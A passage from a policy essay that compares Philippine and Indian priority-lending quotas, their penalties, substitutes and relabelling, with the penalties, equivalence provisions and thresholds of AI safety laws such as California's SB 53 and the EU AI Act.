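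Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule, not just on whether its revenue is large enough to afford the fine. For an AI developer, the largest gain may be an earlier release. Kodama and Chen note that Europe's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. To use invented figures, suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue has a new model that would add 10% to it, or about $11 million a day. If skipping the evaluation let the developer release the model four weeks sooner, it would gain about $307 million in sales.

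A $1 million fine would cancel out a little over two hours of that gain. If New York and Illinois each imposed the same fine for the same lapse, the total would be $3 million, or 1% of the gain. The maximum European fine would be $1.2 billion. A developer that cared only about money would wait if it expected more than a 26% chance of paying that fine in full. If half the extra sales went on computing and other costs, the gain would halve and the threshold would fall to 13%. A developer that feared losing customers to a rival for good would estimate a larger gain.

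California's act does not require a 20-day evaluation, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it. But a developer that promised one in its published framework and then skipped it could owe the fine for breaking that framework.

### Per violation, per day or per model

The amount a developer could owe in California depends on what counts as one violation. The penalty clause does not mention days or models. A developer that releases a model after skipping four tests promised in its framework might have committed one violation or four. If the model stays on sale for a month, the attorney general might try to count each day as a separate violation. In the invented example, daily counting over four weeks would bring the maximum penalty to $28 million, only 9% of the gain. The state would need to prove 307 violations to take back the entire gain.

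The Philippine penalty rises with the size of the shortfall, and the bank pays it again every quarter until it meets the quota. In Europe, the Commission must consider an infringement's gravity and duration when it sets a fine, but the fine cannot exceed the 3% limit.

Philippine rules also penalise false reporting separately from a lending shortfall. A bank that lends too little pays the 0.5% penalty, while under the central bank's 2011 circular, one that files a false report faces a separate daily fine until it corrects the report. If the falsehood was wilful, the bank also faces administrative sanctions and possible criminal charges. The directors and officers responsible can also be punished. California's AI law sets the same $1 million limit for a late document and a false statement about catastrophic risk, with the fine for each depending on its severity.

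These powers are recent, and the New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force. Courts have had little time to decide what counts as a violation, and developers have little evidence for estimating their chance of paying the maximum penalty.

### Orders to stop, and other costs

Unlike a fine, an order to stop doesn't let the developer continue by paying. In the invented example, taking the new model off the market for three months would cost about $1 billion in sales, nearly as much as the largest European fine. The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine a provider that refuses, but the 3% limit also applies to that fine.

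SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine. But California's general unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to halt unlawful business practices. If a court accepted that a breach of SB 53 was such a practice, the developer could face an injunction as well as the fine. That possibility is the strongest reason not to treat $1 million as the full penalty for a violation in California.

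Breaking a safety law can also cost a developer money beyond the statutory penalty. Government agencies and large companies can refuse to buy from the developer, and a few lost contracts could easily exceed $1 million. People injured by the model can sue, and a broken safety promise would be useful evidence. But if a developer skips a test and no one is injured, no one can sue, and the developer keeps the gain from releasing early.

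Reputation probably matters more for frontier AI developers than it did for Philippine banks. The Agricultural Credit Policy Council's tables give compliance by type of bank, so they don't show which banks fell short. A frontier developer publishes its framework under its own name, and critics can compare its promises with its visible conduct.

Outsiders cannot see much of the noncompliance, because testing takes place inside the company. SB 53 therefore relies partly on staff to report it. As Kodama and Chen explain, the act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, and California law protects any employee in the state who reports a breach of the act. These protections raise the chance of detection, which in the cost model has the same effect as a larger fine. But because the fine is limited to $1 million, it would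 not outweigh four weeks of extra sales in the example even if detection were certain. To outweigh them, a report would also have to lead to an injunction, lost customers or a lawsuit.

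## Substitutes the law accepts, from farm bonds to codes of practice

Philippine banks that did not want to lend to farmers could turn to alternative compliance instead of paying the penalty. The 2009 act and the central bank's 2011 rules chiefly accepted:

- bonds from two state-owned banks, which had to use the proceeds for farm and land-reform lending
- other debt securities that financed farm activities and that the government had declared eligible
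- shares in accredited rural lenders and in state bodies that guarantee or insure farm credit
- wholesale loans to rural lenders, which then lent to farmers
- loans to other banks against those banks' own farm loans

Some of these substitutes come closer to a farm loan than others. A wholesale loan reaches farmers through a lender that knows them, and may reach more of them than a large Manila bank would. A state bank's bond adds farm credit only if the state bank makes loans it would not otherwise have made. Shares in a crop insurer may make farm lending safer, but they don't provide any loans to farmers.

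In 2021, banks' holdings of these assets grew by 23%, from ₱332.8 billion to ₱410.8 billion, according to the Agricultural Credit Policy Council. Their direct loans grew by 16%, from ₱380.8 billion to ₱441.0 billion, so more than half of the increase in compliance came from substitutes. The council publishes only one total for all the alternatives, which doesn't show how much of the money reached farmers.

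Rural and cooperative banks used substitutes too. In 2020 their substitute holdings were 3.2% of their loanable funds, compared with 4.8% at the big universal and commercial banks, and they used most of them for the land-reform quota. The two groups differed far more in direct lending, which was 23% of loanable funds at the rural banks and 5% at the big ones. Both had the same list of alternatives, so the list alone can't explain why the big banks lent so little. Farm loans were probably much cheaper for rural banks to make.

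The penalty also limited how good a substitute could be. A bank that fell short paid 0.5% a year, so it would not give up more than half a percentage point of return to hold a bond instead. Banks that cared only about cost would not have bought a bond that financed riskier farmers and therefore paid investors one percentage point less.

### India's low-interest deposits

An Indian bank that misses its priority sector target has to lend money cheaply to a development fund, usually the Rural Infrastructure Development Fund (RIDF), which finances works such as irrigation and rural roads. The directions of the Reserve Bank of India (2025), as amended in January 2026, set out the procedure:

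1. Each quarter, the Reserve Bank compares a bank's priority lending with its target. It normally calculates the target on the bank's adjusted net bank credit (ANBC) a year earlier.
2. At the end of the financial year in March, it averages the four quarterly results, so a surplus in one quarter offsets a shortfall in another.
3. It tells each bank with an average shortfall how much to deposit and in which fund. Besides the RIDF, there are funds for housing and small business.
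4. The bank earns interest below the Bank Rate, a benchmark set by the Reserve Bank. The gap is two, three or four percentage points, depending on the size of the shortfall.

The Reserve Bank raised its main policy rate by half a percentage point to 6% on 4 December 2026 (Hindustan Times, *RBI raises repo rate by 50 basis points to 6% amid inflation*, 2026). The Bank Rate is now 6.25%, and banks earn 5.75% on spare cash they leave with the Reserve Bank overnight (The Indian Awaaz, *Text of Policy Statement of RBI Governor*, 2026). The last column below compares the fund's interest with that overnight rate, since any bank could earn at least that much without risk.

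| Shortfall against the overall target | Interest on the deposit | At the current Bank Rate | Yearly loss per ₹100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 percentage points | Bank Rate minus 2 | 4.25% | ₹1.50 |
| 5 to less than 10 points | Bank Rate minus 3 | 3.25% | ₹2.50 |
| 10 points or more | Bank Rate minus 4 | 2.25% | ₹3.50 |

Suppose a bank has an ANBC of ₹1,000 billion and priority loans of ₹340 billion. Its target is 40%, or ₹400 billion, so it is short by ₹60 billion, or six percentage points. If the Reserve Bank asks it to deposit the full ₹60 billion, the bank earns 3.25% on the deposit, or ₹1.95 billion a year. Overnight deposits would have earned ₹3.45 billion, which is ₹1.5 billion more. If ordinary loans would have earned 8% after costs, a figure invented for this example, they would have brought in ₹2.85 billion more than the Reserve Bank deposit.

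Either way, missing the target costs an Indian bank several times as much per unit of shortfall as it costs a Philippine bank, although the fund eventually repays the Indian bank's capital.

The lower interest rate applies to the whole deposit, so a bank's earnings jump at each threshold. At a shortfall of exactly five points, the bank in the example would earn ₹1.63 billion on a deposit of ₹50 billion. If it raised its average priority lending by ₹0.1 billion, it would move into the band with the higher rate and earn ₹2.12 billion. Lending a little more is therefore worth a lot to a bank whose shortfall is at or just above a threshold, but very little to one in the middle of a band.

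These deposits also substitute for lending. The Reserve Bank of India explained, in answers to banks' questions last updated in November 2021, that money deposited with the agricultural development bank that runs the RIDF counts towards both the overall target and the agriculture target. The current directions still list such deposits as agricultural lending. So when a bank misses its target one year, the deposit it makes helps it meet the target in later years, for as long as the money stays there.

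The State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, relies heavily on such substitutes. Dev and colleagues find that between 2020 and 2025 it lent an average of 26.5% of its ANBC directly to priority borrowers, against the 40% target. Its shortfall deposits averaged 7.9% over a shorter and later period, and its net purchases of certificates came to 4.3%. Loans bought from other lenders and loans passed on through intermediaries add about one point. The total is nearly 40%, about a third of which comes from these substitutes.

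### Buying another bank's surplus

A bank that has, or expects to have, more qualifying loans than it needs can sell priority sector lending certificates (PSLCs) on the Reserve Bank's electronic trading platform, in multiples of ₹2.5 million. A bank with too few qualifying loans buys the certificates for a market fee. The Reserve Bank then subtracts their face value from the seller's priority lending and adds it to the buyer's.

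A bank can sell certificates worth up to half of its previous year's priority lending before it has made the loans behind them. If it hasn't made enough loans by the reporting date, the shortfall counts as its own, and it may have to make a deposit.

Every certificate expires on 31 March, whenever the bank bought it. In an example from the Reserve Bank's directions, one bank buys ₹1 billion of certificates in July 2025 and another buys the same amount on 30 March 2026. The first can count them on three quarterly reporting dates and the second on one. Since the Reserve Bank averages the four quarters, the July purchase adds ₹750 million to the buyer's average for the year and the March purchase adds ₹250 million.

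Dev and colleagues model how many certificates a profit-seeking bank will buy. It keeps buying until

*return on one more ordinary loan − return on one more priority loan = average price of a certificate*

A bank that would earn 8% on an ordinary loan and 6.5% on a farm loan will pay up to ₹1.50 for the right to count another bank's ₹100 of farm loans. A bank that is good at farm lending gives up less return by making farm loans, so it gains by selling that right. The fee therefore moves money from banks that find priority lending expensive to banks that find it cheap, while the country's total priority lending stays the same.

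### Specialists or permanent buyers

Supporters of certificates see this as specialisation. Small finance banks, which India licensed to serve small borrowers, lent an average of 103% of their ANBC directly to the priority sector and sold certificates worth 15.6%. The first figure can exceed 100% partly because selling certificates reduces the seller's ANBC. Private banks also sell certificates for types of lending in which they are strong. According to Dev and colleagues, these banks' direct loans to micro enterprises rose from 8.1% of ANBC in 2020–21 to 12.1% in the first three quarters of 2025–26, well above the 7.5% sub-target, and by then they were selling certificates worth 2.2%.

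The other reading is that a bank that can always meet the target by buying certificates never has to learn how to serve the borrowers it avoids. Private banks' loans to small and marginal farmers, who work up to two hectares, fit this reading better. The sub-target for these loans is 10% of adjusted net bank credit (ANBC). Between 2020–21 and the first three quarters of 2025–26, the banks' own loans fell from 4.4% of ANBC to 3.6%, while certificates for other banks' lending rose from 2.0% to 4.2%, overtaking direct loans.

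These lenders' direct loans to small farmers rose from about ₹1,550 billion to ₹2,460 billion over the period, as their total lending grew even faster. After five more years of buying, the lenders were still no closer to meeting the sub-target with their own loans.

Dev and colleagues' model gives one reason why a bank that buys certificates might keep buying them. Headquarters sets a priority lending target for each district based on the returns that local managers report. It judges the managers on whether they meet the target and how much profit they make. Without certificates, headquarters has to get the loans from some district. Once it can buy certificates, a manager gains by understating the returns on priority loans, because headquarters will then buy more certificates and give him an easier target. The bank could therefore pay for certificates while passing up profitable farm loans.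 The paper doesn't test whether managers behave like this, and a bank with good data on past loans would be harder to mislead.

The State Bank's record doesn't fully fit either reading. Its direct farm lending stayed between 10.2% and 10.7% of ANBC throughout, while its purchases of agricultural certificates rose to 3.8% and then almost stopped in 2025–26. But its direct lending to micro enterprises grew from 3.6% to 5.2% while it was also buying micro-enterprise certificates, so being able to buy them did not stop it from expanding its own lending.

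### Where the loans go

When a buyer cuts its own lending and pays a specialist seller instead, credit may move from a poor district to a better-served one. Dev and colleagues find that the banks selling certificates do most of their farm lending in the south and west, while buyers' farm lending is more widely spread. Priority credit in India is already concentrated, with 63 of 809 districts receiving about 46% of it. The north-east, the Himalayan states and much of the east get little.

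To measure this, the paper assigns the effect of each bank's certificates to districts in proportion to the bank's new priority lending there, so a district with a tenth of that lending gets a tenth of the effect. On this measure, certificates changed priority credit by less than 10% in most districts, and the same district might gain one year and lose the next. This is why the paper found no clear regional trend.

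The method could miss the most serious cases. If certificates let a bank stop expanding in a poor district altogether, it has no new lending there, so the calculation assigns that district none of the effect. The method also assumes that ordinary loans earn similar returns everywhere in India, which the paper calls a strong assumption. The result is good evidence against a large, steady drain from the same districts, but weaker evidence about places where buyers stayed away.

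The Reserve Bank deals with regional gaps in credit separately. It counts each additional ₹100 of priority credit as ₹125 in districts where such credit is below ₹9,000 per person, and as ₹90 where it exceeds ₹42,000. Only loans that a bank makes directly receive these weights, so a bank can't get the higher weight by buying certificates.

### How India limits its substitutes

India has kept its substitutes but made them less attractive, for example by raising the penalty on deposits and, earlier, by capping indirect lending. In October 1993, the Reserve Bank split the 18% agriculture target into a minimum of 13.5% for direct loans and a maximum of 4.5% for indirect ones. That maximum is the cap *K* on a cheap activity in the cost model. A bank could fill only a quarter of its farm quota with indirect lending, however cheap it became.

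The present cap covers on-lending, in which a bank lends to an intermediary that lends to the final borrower. A bank's loans to housing finance companies, most other non-bank lenders and a state body that funds cooperatives can total no more than 5% of its priority lending in the previous year. For a bank that just meets its 40% target, that is about 2% of ANBC. Private banks' loans through housing finance companies and non-bank lenders other than microfinance firms rose from 0.7% of ANBC in 2020–21 to 1.9% in 2025–26, so the cap is probably starting to constrain some of them. The cap doesn't apply to ordinary commercial banks' loans to microfinance firms, and the directions set no similar limit on how many certificates these banks can buy.

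Separate certificates for separate sub-targets stop a bank from using the cheapest kind of priority loan to make up for a shortfall in the most expensive. The four types cover agriculture, small and marginal farmers, micro enterprises, and a general category for everything else. A bank that lends too little to small farmers has to buy small-farmer certificates, because a general certificate counts only towards the overall target. The small-farmer certificate also counts towards the targets for agriculture, non-corporate farmers and weaker sections, so it is worth more to buyers and rewards the banks that make those loans. Shortfall deposits don't count towards the small-farmer, micro-enterprise or weaker-section sub-targets.

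Certificates lapse each March, so a bank that relies on them has to buy new ones every year. Each time, it compares the fee with the cost of making its own loans, and a seller needs a new surplus to sell more. If certificates were permanent, a bank could buy enough once and ignore the quota afterward, even if the seller later stopped lending to farmers.

There is a less obvious limit in the way the Reserve Bank calculates the target. Certificates that a bank buys count towards its ANBC as well as its priority lending, so they raise the next year's target. For a bank whose lending is steady and which buys the same amount every year,

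*certificates needed = gap ÷ (1 − 0.4)*

If the bank with ₹1,000 billion in ANBC and ₹340 billion in priority loans relies on certificates alone, it must buy ₹100 billion of them a year to close a ₹60 billion gap. Buying them raises its ANBC to ₹1,100 billion and its target to ₹440 billion, which its loans and certificates then exactly meet. Switching ₹60 billion of ordinary loans to priority borrowers would also have closed the gap, because it would have left ANBC unchanged. Selling certificates lowers a bank's ANBC, so a similar bank with a ₹60 billion surplus can sell ₹100 billion. Together, the two banks still lend exactly 40% of their credit to the priority sector.

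### Equivalence in AI law

AI laws also let a developer meet a duty by doing something else that lawmakers regard as equivalent. This resembles alternative compliance in form, but every AI provision below requires more work than buying a farm bond, which let a bank meet part of its quota without making a farm loan.

The EU's AI Act states its duties for the most capable models in general terms. For example, providers must report serious incidents without undue delay. Until a European standard is available, a provider can rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate.

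On paper, the code is at least as demanding as the act. For example, it turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of 2 to 15 days and spells out the time and access that evaluators should get. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, complaining that the code went far beyond the act. It would have had no reason to object if the code were an easy substitute. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

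The code could still become the easier route in practice, depending partly on how the Commission divides its attention between signatories and other companies. Much of the code relies on words such as "adequate", which each developer interprets first and the Commission checks later. If the Commission examined non-signatories closely but accepted signatories' paperwork without checking it, signing would take less work than complying. If it rarely challenged companies that chose their own methods, refusing to sign would be easier.

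European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to one, a provider that meets it is presumed to comply with the act. This gives the provider more legal protection than the code does, because the Commission would have to show why meeting the standard was not enough.

The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. A documentation standard would not settle whether a provider had evaluated its model properly, just as a general certificate in India does not count as lending to small farmers. Within its scope, however, a weak standard would weaken the duty for everyone who used it. Company engineers help write these standards because they often know the technology best, but their employers benefit from tests they can already pass. A standard can also become outdated as models change, which matters more for AI than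 for most products.

**Model cards as transparency reports.** Before California's SB 53 required transparency reports, developers already published model cards or system cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results. Under the act, a card counts as the report if it contains the required information. For a large developer, that includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

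The accepted act is as demanding as the original one because the required content is the same. The developer saves only the work of putting that content into a second document. A card that leaves out the risk assessments doesn't comply, however long it is. This makes the provision the clearest case of efficient flexibility among the AI rules, although it doesn't make the required content any more informative.

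**Another government's rules.** SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance on reporting critical safety incidents, if their requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then meet California's reporting duty by declaring that it intends to follow a designated federal rule and following it. If it breaks that rule, it also breaks California law, so a developer could make voluntary federal guidance binding on itself.

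However, the federal rule does not have to require that the report be sent to California. The developer would do the same work, but the state might learn of an incident later, or not at all, unless a federal agency passed the report on. A federal report is a full substitute if the aim is to make developers investigate their accidents, but a poor one if California needs the information to warn its own hospitals or police. The provision covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports.

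### The case against filing everything twice

The argument for equivalence is strongest just after a serious incident. From January 2027, one incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission, with different deadlines. The people who understand the incident best would have to help write all four while trying to contain it. If the reports contain the same facts, the extra three don't make the public safer, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests they could make the public less safe by diverting staff attention from the incident.

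Developers can avoid some of this duplication without any special provision. A safety framework is a public document, so one version can serve several states if it meets all their requirements. New York requires more detail than California, so the cheapest approach may be to write one framework to New York's standard and use it everywhere. A developer could likewise build one incident procedure around the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois. Minimising costs pushes a developer towards the stricter rule here because it has to satisfy every state at once. A bank choosing among substitutes needed only one asset that its regulator would accept, so it went for the weaker one.

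Formal equivalence removes that pressure, because it lets the developer choose which rule to follow. This is harmless while the accepted rule is as strict as the original, but a federal agency could later narrow its definition of an incident or stop reading the reports, which would weaken California's duty without a vote by the state legislature. SB 53 lets the state withdraw a designation and restore the original duty, but officials would first have to notice the change. The designation stays in force until they revoke it, whereas an Indian certificate lapses on 31 March and a bank that still needs one must buy another.

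## Relabelling existing business to fit the legal definition

Relabelling is often the cheapest substitute, since the bank counts a loan it would have made anyway. It can happen in two ways, both of which have occurred in India. The regulator may widen the definition of a qualifying loan, which is lawful and public, or a bank may read an unchanged definition too generously, which breaks the rule but can go unnoticed for years.

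### How India widened the meaning of farm credit

In 2004 India's government promised to double bank credit to agriculture within three years. Farm credit grew by 17.8% a year after inflation between 2001 and 2011, up from 2.6% a year in the previous decade. Ramakumar and Chavan, in *Bank Credit to Agriculture in India in the 2000s*, used the Reserve Bank's statistics to find out where the money went.

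Loans of under ₹200,000 fell from 92.2% of direct farm credit (lending to the producers themselves) in 1990 to 48% in 2011. The share held by urban and metropolitan branches rose from 12.2% in 1995 to 25.6% in 2011. In West Bengal, metropolitan branches alone, most of them in Kolkata, held 40%.

Both trends need some discounting. Inflation pushes loans over a line fixed in rupees, and Ramakumar and Chavan had no account-level data to correct for it. They defend the line with the example of a cooperative bank in Pune, which in 2014–15 would lend at most ₹192,000 to a farmer with five acres of sugarcane, one of the costliest crops to finance. The example supports the line for seasonal crop loans, but direct credit also includes loans for tractors and irrigation, which could take an ordinary family farm over it. Inflation and equipment loans are less likely to explain the rise in loans above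 ₹100 million, from 0.3% of direct credit in 1990 to 11% in 2011, because no smallholder borrows on that scale.

In 2006 the Reserve Bank began classifying towns by a newer census, and the urban share jumped from 15.7% to 20.1% that year. The share rose by 3.5 points under the old classification, up to 2005, and by 5.5 points under the new one, from 2006. So about nine points of the total rise of about thirteen reflect a change in lending, and some or all of the rest may come from the reclassification of towns.

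The rules had changed well before 2004. Until 1993, only direct loans counted towards the 18% farm target. The 4.5% ceiling on indirect lending, introduced that year, loosened the rule by letting indirect loans count towards the farm target for the first time. Indirect loans above the ceiling still counted towards the overall 40% target.

From the late 1990s the Reserve Bank repeatedly expanded the range of loans that counted as indirect farm credit. It added new kinds of commercial and export-oriented farming business, raised the size limits on loans that already qualified, and included loans to companies and partnerships. It also broadened the definition of direct credit and raised its limits. Between 2002 and 2010, indirect loans supplied 26% of the growth in farm credit. Little of that growth came from the traditional kinds, such as loans to fertiliser dealers and electricity boards.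 Loans classed as "other" grew from 57% of indirect credit in 1999 to 74% in 2007.

Y. V. Reddy, who later became the Reserve Bank's governor, warned in 2001 that the broader definition was "overestimating credit flows to actual agricultural operations". A government task force went further in 2010 and asked for closer scrutiny of whom banks were classifying as farmers. It had noticed, among other things, that banks made a large share of the year's farm loans in March.

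### The case for counting warehouses

There is a serious case for the wider definition. A farmer whose tomatoes rot before they reach a buyer gains little from a bigger crop loan, but may gain a lot from a cold store that someone else borrows to build. The Indian Banks' Association made a similar argument in 2008, when it recommended lending to companies that process and export crops or that contract with farmers to grow them. It suggested that contract farming could bring credit to small farmers and tenants.

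Ramakumar and Chavan agree that farmers need supporting businesses to make use of more credit, and object only when loans to those businesses displace loans to farmers. Loans of under ₹200,000 grew even as their share of farm credit shrank. They came to roughly ₹1,900 billion in 2011, about twice all farm credit in 2004, before adjusting for inflation. But we can't tell how much displacement occurred, because nobody can observe how much more small loans would have grown if loans to food companies had not counted towards the quota.

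If the new loans had mainly paid for farming equipment and facilities, investment in agriculture should have risen with credit. It did until 2001–02, but after that credit grew faster than investment. This is only weak evidence against the defence, because national accounts may record a food factory or a warehouse under another sector.

In 2004 the Reserve Bank's advisory committee on farm credit refused the banks' request to lift the 4.5% ceiling because it thought they might neglect direct lending. But the Reserve Bank based many of that year's additions to the definition on the same committee's report, so more kinds of business became eligible to count under the unchanged ceiling.

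Banks did not need to misreport anything to do this, so an inspector would find nothing wrong. A regulator that widens a definition while raising a target can announce success even if banks change little of what they do. The 2022 Philippine law carries the same risk because it added loans for airports and hospitals to the qualifying list.

### Loans larger than the farm needed

Banks have also counted loans that the definition did not cover. On 17 January 2026, ICICI Bank, one of India's largest private banks, told reporters that the Reserve Bank had ordered it to set aside ₹12.83 billion against a group of farm loans. The annual supervisory review had found that the terms of the loans did not fully comply with the requirements for agricultural priority lending, according to ICICI Bank's *Media conference call for quarter ended December 31, 2025* (2026). The bank had been making such loans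 since 2012. The portfolio under review was between ₹200 billion and ₹250 billion, and most of that range is more than a quarter of the bank's rural lending.

HDFC Bank announced its results the same day. When an analyst asked about farm loans, the finance chief said the bank had taken a charge of about ₹5 billion (₹500 crore) after its own inspection (HDFC Bank, *Q3 FY '26 Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). He also named the rule at issue, the scale of finance, which separates what a farm needs from anything more the farmer borrows.

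The scale is an amount per acre or hectare for each crop. The Pune cooperative's figure for sugarcane works out at ₹38,400 an acre, or ₹192,000 for a farmer with five acres. Suppose a bank lends that farmer ₹500,000. In the simplest version of the test, ₹192,000 counts as farm credit and the other ₹308,000 counts as an ordinary loan, even though the borrower is a real farmer and repays on time.

Outlook Money's *RBI Flags Priority Sector Lending Lapses* reports that ICICI's loans either exceeded the scale or lacked full documents. ICICI would not describe the Reserve Bank's objections, but said that the loans were secured, that it had made them directly, and that borrowers were repaying as before. A routine check for bad debts would therefore have found no problem with them.

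In a third case, three months earlier, Axis Bank (2025) set aside ₹12.31 billion after a similar inspection of two kinds of crop loan, one offered since 2015 and the other since 2021. It withdrew both products and stopped counting the loans, worth about ₹240 billion, towards its quota. To make up the shortfall, it bought certificates. It spent ₹9.48 billion on additional certificates that quarter, although it did not say whether all of them replaced the crop loans. As in the cost model, when the bank could no longer use one way of meeting the quota, it turned to the next cheapest, which here was paying to count another bank's lending.

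These cases don't show that the banks intended to deceive anyone. A bank can misread a rule honestly, and an ICICI executive spoke of a "revised understanding" with the regulator. But a bank has little reason to look for a misreading that always leads it to count too many loans, because the error is worth money.

### What the charge cost

The money was a provision, which a bank deducts from profit and holds against possible losses. ICICI's quarterly profit fell by 4%, but would have risen by 4.1% without the provision. ICICI must hold the provision until borrowers repay the loans or the bank renews them on terms that comply. The bank confirmed that it could then return the money to profit, which it could not do with a fine.

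Axis's provision will not shrink until March 2028 or until the last of the loans closes, whichever comes first. It started at about 5% of the loans and will become a larger share of the remaining balance as loans close. The bank therefore has a strong reason to clear the last few loans but gains nothing from clearing only half of them.

ICICI's executive attributed the charge to farm loans in the priority sector needing smaller provisions than ordinary loans, but that difference is too small to explain the amount. An analyst on Axis's call put the usual rates at 0.25% for these farm loans and 0.40% for ordinary loans. On ₹240 billion of loans, the difference is ₹0.36 billion, about 3% of what Axis had to set aside. The Reserve Bank evidently intended the charge to do more than correct the accounts.

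Even so, the provision may not be the largest cost of the misclassification. Under the Reserve Bank of India's current directions, misclassified loans are deducted from the bank's total for the year in which it counted them, and the bank must make up any resulting shortfall with low-interest deposits in later years. If the Reserve Bank disallowed ₹200 billion and asked for the full amount, the deposits would cost ICICI about ₹3 billion a year at the least punitive rate, compared with leaving the money at the central bank overnight. ICICI hopes to avoid much of this by making the loans comply with the rules.

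The bank would have saved a similar sum in each year that it counted ₹200 billion of such loans and would otherwise have missed its quota, so the delay before the charge matters more than its size. The order came more than a decade after ICICI's first such loans, and the bank declined to say whether inspectors had raised them before.

### How the Reserve Bank tightened the definition

The main fix for the wider definition was to set minimum shares within it. In 2015 a working group proposed that banks lend 8% of their adjusted credit to small and marginal farmers, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI releases Report of the Internal Working Group*. The other ten percentage points of the farm target could go to larger farmers, farm infrastructure and related businesses. The group proposed loosening the rules for this portion by putting no limit on the size of loans for infrastructure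 and processing.

The Reserve Bank has since tightened the rules further. Of the 18% target for agriculture, 14 points must now go to farmers who are not companies, including 10 for small and marginal farmers. That leaves at most four points for farming companies, warehouses, food processors and shortfall deposits, slightly less than the old ceiling on indirect loans. A loan for a warehouse or a food plant counts only if the borrower's total from all banks is no more than ₹1 billion, and most loans to farming companies have a limit of ₹40 million per borrower.

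How well a minimum for lending to small farmers protects them depends on how the rules define a small farmer. A loan of up to ₹250,000 to someone who only keeps cows or hens counts, with no test of landholding. A bank looking for cheap small-farmer loans therefore has a reason to look there first. This is an inference from the rule, as the 2025 inspections concerned other loans.

Under the directions, banks can also no longer count loans secured on gold jewellery that they acquire from non-bank lenders, whether they buy the loans outright or buy securities backed by them. Because the jewellery covers the debt, the lender hardly needs to know what the borrower does for a living, and it is easy to call the loan agricultural. The exclusion does not cover gold loans that a bank makes itself.

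For every priority loan, the bank must check that the borrower spends the money on the approved purpose. Axis is now doing this late for its old crop loans, sorting them into farm use and household consumption as they come up for renewal, according to what it can verify. But even complete receipts cannot show what a loan effectively paid for, because a farmer can buy seed with the loan and spend the savings he had set aside for seed on a wedding.

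An inspector eventually caught the three banks by comparing their actual loans with the rule. The Reserve Bank could do this because it wrote the rule, reviews every bank each year and can order a charge without going to court, and few AI regulators are in that position.

### Thresholds of compute and revenue

Banks relabel existing business to bring it within a legal definition, whereas AI developers would usually want to fall outside one, because the definitions in AI law mostly determine who has duties and which models those duties cover.

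California's SB 53 covers a general-purpose model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations. The act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer, so splitting training into stages does not avoid the threshold. For example, a run of 9 × 10^25 operations followed by 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning exceeds it.

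Distillation is a more promising route. A developer trains a very large model, keeps it private, and uses its output to teach a smaller one. If the smaller model's own training stays under 10^26 operations, the developer could argue that the smaller model needs no transparency report. This would add little expense, because developers already distil models to make them cheaper to run. The rest of the act would still apply to the developer because it trained the large model. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 addressed this route by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

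The European threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count computing used to make synthetic training data. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. A developer that sells in both places would therefore gain little from staying under California's limit. No developer is known to have cut a training run short to avoid either law, though it would be hard to tell if one had. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because other methods gave better returns.

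California's act places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, counting the revenue of all affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A company above that threshold therefore can't avoid these duties by moving its laboratory into a separate firm with few sales unless it gives up control of that firm. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so a laboratory funded by such investors could train a very large model, sell nothing, and face only the lighter duties.

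That gap comes from the definition itself, so a firm can exploit it without any scheme. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was stronger against schemes because it told courts to look past corporate structures that companies had built to escape liability unreasonably. SB 53 relies on the affiliate rule instead. Here too the risk is inferred, and it hardly exists for the biggest developers. Alphabet, for example, could not hide revenue on its scale, and the saving would not justify the effort.

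From 2027, California's technology department must review the definitions each year and recommend changes, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### When an update counts as a new model

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. Each large developer chooses its own test and must explain it in its safety framework.

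Calling a release an update takes no effort, so this boundary is the easiest in the act to move. The act guards against abuse by requiring the developer to publish its test and follow it, and by barring false or misleading statements about having done so. But a developer could satisfy those rules by honestly applying a vague test.

There is good reason to leave some room, because developers change their models constantly and many changes fix a bug or adjust the tone of replies. If each one required a full round of tests, evaluators would have less time for the important releases. A fixed number would also become outdated quickly, because a small amount of extra training can matter more than a large one.

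Whether an AI upgrade needs a new safety evaluation can depend on how the developer labels it. In February 2026, Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, which it describes as a reasoning mode that has Gemini use more computing on a hard problem before it answers. On that description, the upgrade changes how a model runs, and the safety evaluation of the underlying model might still cover it. Critics objected that Google had released a large jump in ability without new safety results. By Google's own figures, the upgrade raised Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, from 45.1% to 84.6%.

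A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and described it as the upgraded core intelligence behind those results. In the accompanying model card, Google reported safety tests, including cybersecurity tests in Deep Think mode, and said the mode did not appear to make the model more capable in that domain. This answers part of the criticism, since Google did test the model in that mode and the finding was reassuring. But Google's description of the model also weakens the idea that the upgrade was only a change of mode. If 3.1 Pro was already behind the upgrade, subscribers had access to a new model for a week before Google published its safety test results.

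SB 53 requires the report before or at the time of release, so a week's delay would violate that requirement if the upgrade was a substantial modification. That depends on Google's own criterion and how a court would read it, so the dispute does not establish that Google broke the law.

### Previews and internal use

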